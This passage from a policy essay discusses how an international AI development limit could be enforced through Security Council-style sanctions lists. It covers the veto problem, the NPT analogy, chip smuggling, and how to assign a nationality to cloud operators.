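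Defenders of the veto can cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states accept unequal bargains, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the five permanent members kept their nuclear weapons and promised in principle to disarm, while the other parties gave up such weapons and accepted inspections. Most countries joined anyway. However, that treaty was meant to keep a dangerous technology from spreading beyond the few states that had it. An AI limit would be meant to stop anyone from building the next dangerous system, and the companies most able to build it would be exempt.

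### Violators that neither power wants to protect

The veto is much less of an obstacle when the target is a criminal group, or a company in a country that is close to neither the United States nor China. The two governments have a strong shared interest in stopping others from overtaking them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer might reach the same point in a couple of years. Misuse is also one of the few AI subjects the two governments already discuss. According to VOA, people briefed on preparations for the November summit said that some of the planned talks would deal with managing it.

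A list of such violators could resemble the 1267 list, which great powers have usually agreed on because its targets threaten all of them. It could cover hacking groups that use AI models for attacks, and anyone with a large unregistered cluster of chips. Maggi and Morelli's result suggests deciding these cases by a two-thirds vote and keeping a stricter rule for the leading developers. The two parts of the list could share one inspectorate and one set of identifying details, so a bank or cloud company would have only one place to check.

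Chip smuggling would be the first test of whether the great powers' interests align. The United States treats the smuggling of advanced chips into China as a threat to its security, while China regards the export controls that smugglers evade as illegitimate. China would have no reason to list a broker for breaking American law, but it might list one for selling chips outside a treaty's own register if that register also covered American buyers.

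It can also be hard to tell a third country's company from a great power's. Epoch AI notes that American cloud companies often build data centres abroad and that Chinese companies can rent computing power overseas. If an operator in the Gulf or South-East Asia broke the limit for an American or Chinese customer, the council would have to decide whose company it was listing. Under a two-thirds rule for third-country cases, the customer's government would have a reason to argue that the company was really its own and so belonged under the stricter rule. The treaty would need to define which country a company belongs to in such cases, probably based on who ordered and paid for the training run rather than who owned the building.
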